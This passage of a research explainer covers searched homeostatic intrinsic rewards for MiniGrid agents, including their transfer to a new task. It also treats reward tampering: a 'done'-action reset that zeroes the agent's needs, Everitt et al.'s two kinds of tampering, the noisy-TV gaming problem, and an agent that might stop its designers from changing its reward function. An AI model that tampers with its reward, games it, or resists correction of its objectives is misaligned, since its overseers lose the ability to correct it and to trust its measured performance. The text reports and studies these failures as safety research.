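The first pickup reduces the corresponding need from 0.5 to 0 and earns $0.632 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.16$. This need doesn't refill, so later pickups earn nothing. The need for new views does refill, but as it grows it raises $V$ and makes the reward negative.

The agent cannot collect this reward without limit. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted rewards add up to

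$$V(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}V(h_t) - \gamma^{T-1}V(h_T).$$

When every weight is positive, $V$ is never below zero, so the total cannot exceed the starting drive. For the selected function, this ceiling is about 0.64, the sum of the last column in the table. The total telescopes much as in potential-based shaping, but the guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply because the new drive is not discounted and the final drive depends on what the agent did.

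### Two searches with equal budgets

Metoyer kept only tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for two simple baselines, and used two of them for training. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In UnlockPickup, it has to unlock a door and pick up an object behind it. Metoyer left a third task, KeyCorridor, out of the search. In that task, the key is in a side room with its own door, and the target is behind another door, which is locked.

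Each run lasted about two million steps. Its score was the area under its learning curve, which is the agent's average success rate over all of training. An agent that solved every episode from the start would score 1.

One search used CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the best ones. It drew ten candidates in each of twelve rounds. The other search drew 120 candidates at random. Every candidate got three runs per task, so the two searches took 1,440 runs. Metoyer then gave the best three candidates from each search ten fresh runs per task, which brought the total to 1,560, and froze the best candidate from each search.

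The fresh runs changed the ranking. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower than before, and all three random-search finalists scored higher. The CMA-ES winner fell from 0.692 to 0.596, while the random-search winner rose from 0.610 to 0.632. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, which would explain the falls but not the rises. The two groups also used different random seeds, and Metoyer did not test which explanation is right.

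Random search may have kept up because only a few choices mattered. Candidates did better on average if they had positive weights on pickups and doors and no refill for either. A random draw gets each of these four choices right with probability one half, so about one in sixteen, or seven or eight of the 120, should get all four right. Metoyer noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. One run of each search is also too few to establish which method is better in general.

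### A third task and a better-informed rival

For the final evaluation, Metoyer trained new agents on all three tasks, with 20 runs for each reward. The five rewards were the two searched ones, the primary reward alone, a bonus for views that were rare within the episode, and a hand-designed homeostatic reward from an earlier study. The table gives the mean area under the learning curve and, in brackets, the number of runs that solved the task. A run solved the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training.

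| Reward added to the primary reward | KeyCorridor (new) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Selected by random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Designed by hand | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

Metoyer had registered nine tests of whether the CMA-ES reward would give a larger area than the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and the primary reward alone. It did in all three tests on the new task and in four of the six on the training tasks. The two exceptions were both comparisons with the random-search reward. The numbers of solved runs and all comparisons with the hand-designed reward are descriptive, because Metoyer planned to report them but registered no confirmatory tests for them.

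On KeyCorridor, agents with only the primary reward almost never succeeded, so the searched reward clearly helped. Still, it made only 4 of 20 runs reliable, while the hand-designed reward made all 20 reliable. The hand-designed reward had an advantage on this task because Metoyer had set it to count only key pickups and the opening of the locked door. The searched reward gives a bonus for opening the first door of any kind, so the agent may use up that bonus on the side room. Metoyer suggests this explanation but has not tested it, and the hand-designed reward also differs in having needs that refill. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward counted pickups and doors of any kind, it did much worse than the searched reward.

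All three tasks involve fetching a key and opening a door, so KeyCorridor combines familiar steps into a longer sequence. It is an easier test of transfer than ML10, where an agent that had trained on closing drawers had to open one. The primary reward was also available throughout. The result is evidence of transfer to one related puzzle. Agents solved 20 runs with the hand-designed reward, which might suggest that more transfer is possible.

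### Two kinds of reward tampering

Metoyer then added a shortcut using MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks. In the new version, the action set all four needs to zero, so an agent that took it on the first step received the whole 0.64 at once. Metoyer used the CMA-ES reward to train 40 new agents on DoorKey, 20 with the shortcut and 20 without. These 40 runs and the 300 above make up the 340 runs of the final stage.

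*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward, and distinguishes two kinds. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the function itself or the feedback that trains it. Examples include rats that pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre and forgot to eat and sleep. In input tampering, the function stays the same but the agent corrupts the information that reaches it. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

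Neither kind includes ordinary gaming, such as the bicycle that rode in circles, because the designer's function measured the bicycle's movements correctly but rewarded the wrong ones. Using the paint shaker in Byrnes's objection is input tampering, because the step counter no longer measures walking.

Metoyer's reset is also input tampering. The reward formula stays the same, but the needs it takes as input no longer show what the agent has done. A need of zero normally means the agent has picked up a key or opened a door, but after a reset it means only that the agent pressed the button.

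Everitt and colleagues propose different remedies for the two kinds of tampering. To counter input tampering, designers could make the reward depend on the full history of observations and actions, or on the agent's beliefs about the world. A function that recalculated Metoyer's needs from the record of events would ignore the reset. To counter reward-function tampering, designers could have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. But an agent that also considers how its later self will act may have reason to stop its designers from changing that function, much as the raspberry agent protected its taste for raspberries.

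In a registered test, the reset lowered the mean learning-curve area from 0.829 to 0.136, as Metoyer had predicted. In descriptive comparisons, solved runs fell from 20 to 4, and the area was below the 0.286 that agents reached with no secondary reward, although those agents used different seeds. The search could not reject functions that worked badly with a reset, because it included no resets. The experiment covers only this exploit on one task.

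### A television that always pays

An agent may abandon its task because doing so earns the most reward. The standard example is a curious agent with a television. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for situations in which a network failed to predict what would happen next. With one version of this reward, agents that never saw the game score during training outscored a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still found the primary reward.

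For example, suppose each press of the remote shows 0 or 1 at random, like a fair coin flip. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, however much the agent has learned. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing forever is worth $0.25/0.01 = 25$. If reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, the best policy is to press forever. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the television is unpredictable and the reward measures this correctly.

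Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe this as an open problem. They propose rewarding improvement in prediction, an idea that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces back to Schmidhuber (1991). They compare the logarithm of the current error with that of the error expected from the previous version of the model. The coin's error stays at 0.25, so it yields no reward. If practice with a door reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.05, the agent receives a reward of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, and once the door is fully predictable, it yields no further reward. In their tests, agents with this reward explored more of a noisy maze than agents with rival bonuses.

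Other curiosity rewards have similar problems. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, describe game agents that stayed next to hazards because hazards were rare. They also tested several bonuses in MiniGrid and found that a correction designed to leave the best policy unchanged reduced some of the exploitation of these bonuses.

### Satisfied without solving

Metoyer's reset is different because the reward for an episode without a solution has a ceiling, and the best policy still solves the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) demonstrated this with the hand-designed reward. It has three needs, each starting at 0.5 with a weight of 1, so an episode without a solution can return at most 0.75.

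Metoyer found the shortest solutions to 200 DoorKey layouts and calculated their returns. With the reset available, the best plans pressed it once or twice before going to the goal and returned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents averaged only about 0.7. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, so they are not registered results. They also assume an agent that sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area.

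The failure was large and appeared in registered tests on two tasks. On DoorKey, 2 of 80 runs solved the task with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. On a smaller version of KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs solved the task with the reset and all 20 without it.

The searched reward has the same property on a typical DoorKey layout. Pressing once gives a reward of 0.64, and reaching the goal in 17 steps then adds about 0.83 after discounting, for a total of about 1.47. An agent that never solves the task gets at most 0.64. In the experiment, the reset raised the average secondary reward per episode only from 0.592 to 0.637, far less than the primary reward that the agents lost.

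Late in training, agents with the searched reward pressed the button on 7.9 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. In the earlier study, the typical rate was between 6 and 27 percent, depending on the settings, and the agents' choices were still close to random. It would therefore be misleading to say that the agents learned to press the button instead of solving the puzzle. Metoyer's more cautious summary is that they failed to learn the task.

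Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that presses at random keeps its needs low and collects almost all the secondary reward without doing anything useful, so it mostly learns from that reward when to press. Success at the task is rare at first, and the learning algorithm rescales its signals within each batch of experience, so frequent small rewards from pressing could outweigh an occasional large one from the goal. The training records are consistent with this explanation. Almost every agent reached the goal by chance early on, but of the 77 that did so and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it.

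The same study found another failure in learning without resets. When needs grew quickly, some DoorKey agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, although their other needs kept growing and their total return was far below the return from solving the task. In KeyCorridor, this behaviour appeared early in training and then almost always disappeared.

A ceiling on reward can therefore prevent the television problem but not this one. It limits what the best policy could gain by abandoning the task, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will find that policy. The remedies of Everitt and colleagues likewise address an agent's incentives, and Metoyer's agents already had no incentive to give up the task.

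### Putting a price on the shortcut

In the earlier study, charging for each press worked well. These are the results on DoorKey, with 20 runs for each price:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |
| No reset available | 20 |

Metoyer correctly predicted that higher penalties would help, but expected only about 3 solved runs at a penalty of 0.1. In a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, and Metoyer expected real agents to keep pressing well past that point. The earlier study reported 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed, including this one.

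Penalizing a shortcut works only if the designer knows about it. Metoyer advises that future searches include the exploits one can anticipate and use training tasks that differ more in structure, but this advice has the same limit. The chip machine had the same problem when agents could not put chips back during training.

Some functions within Metoyer's search range would automatically penalize the reset. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for pickups, 0.3 for doors, −1 for drops and 0 for new views, with full relief and no refill. The starting drive is then $0.25 \times (0.3 + 0.3 - 1) = -0.1$, so an immediate reset gives a reward of −0.1, while the first pickup and the first door still give 0.075 each. But dropping an object would give −0.25, which could discourage an agent that has to put down a key before it can pick up something else. Further presses after the first reset would also go unpenalized.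 A search that included the reset could measure whether the protection outweighs the harm from penalizing drops, but Metoyer has not yet run one.
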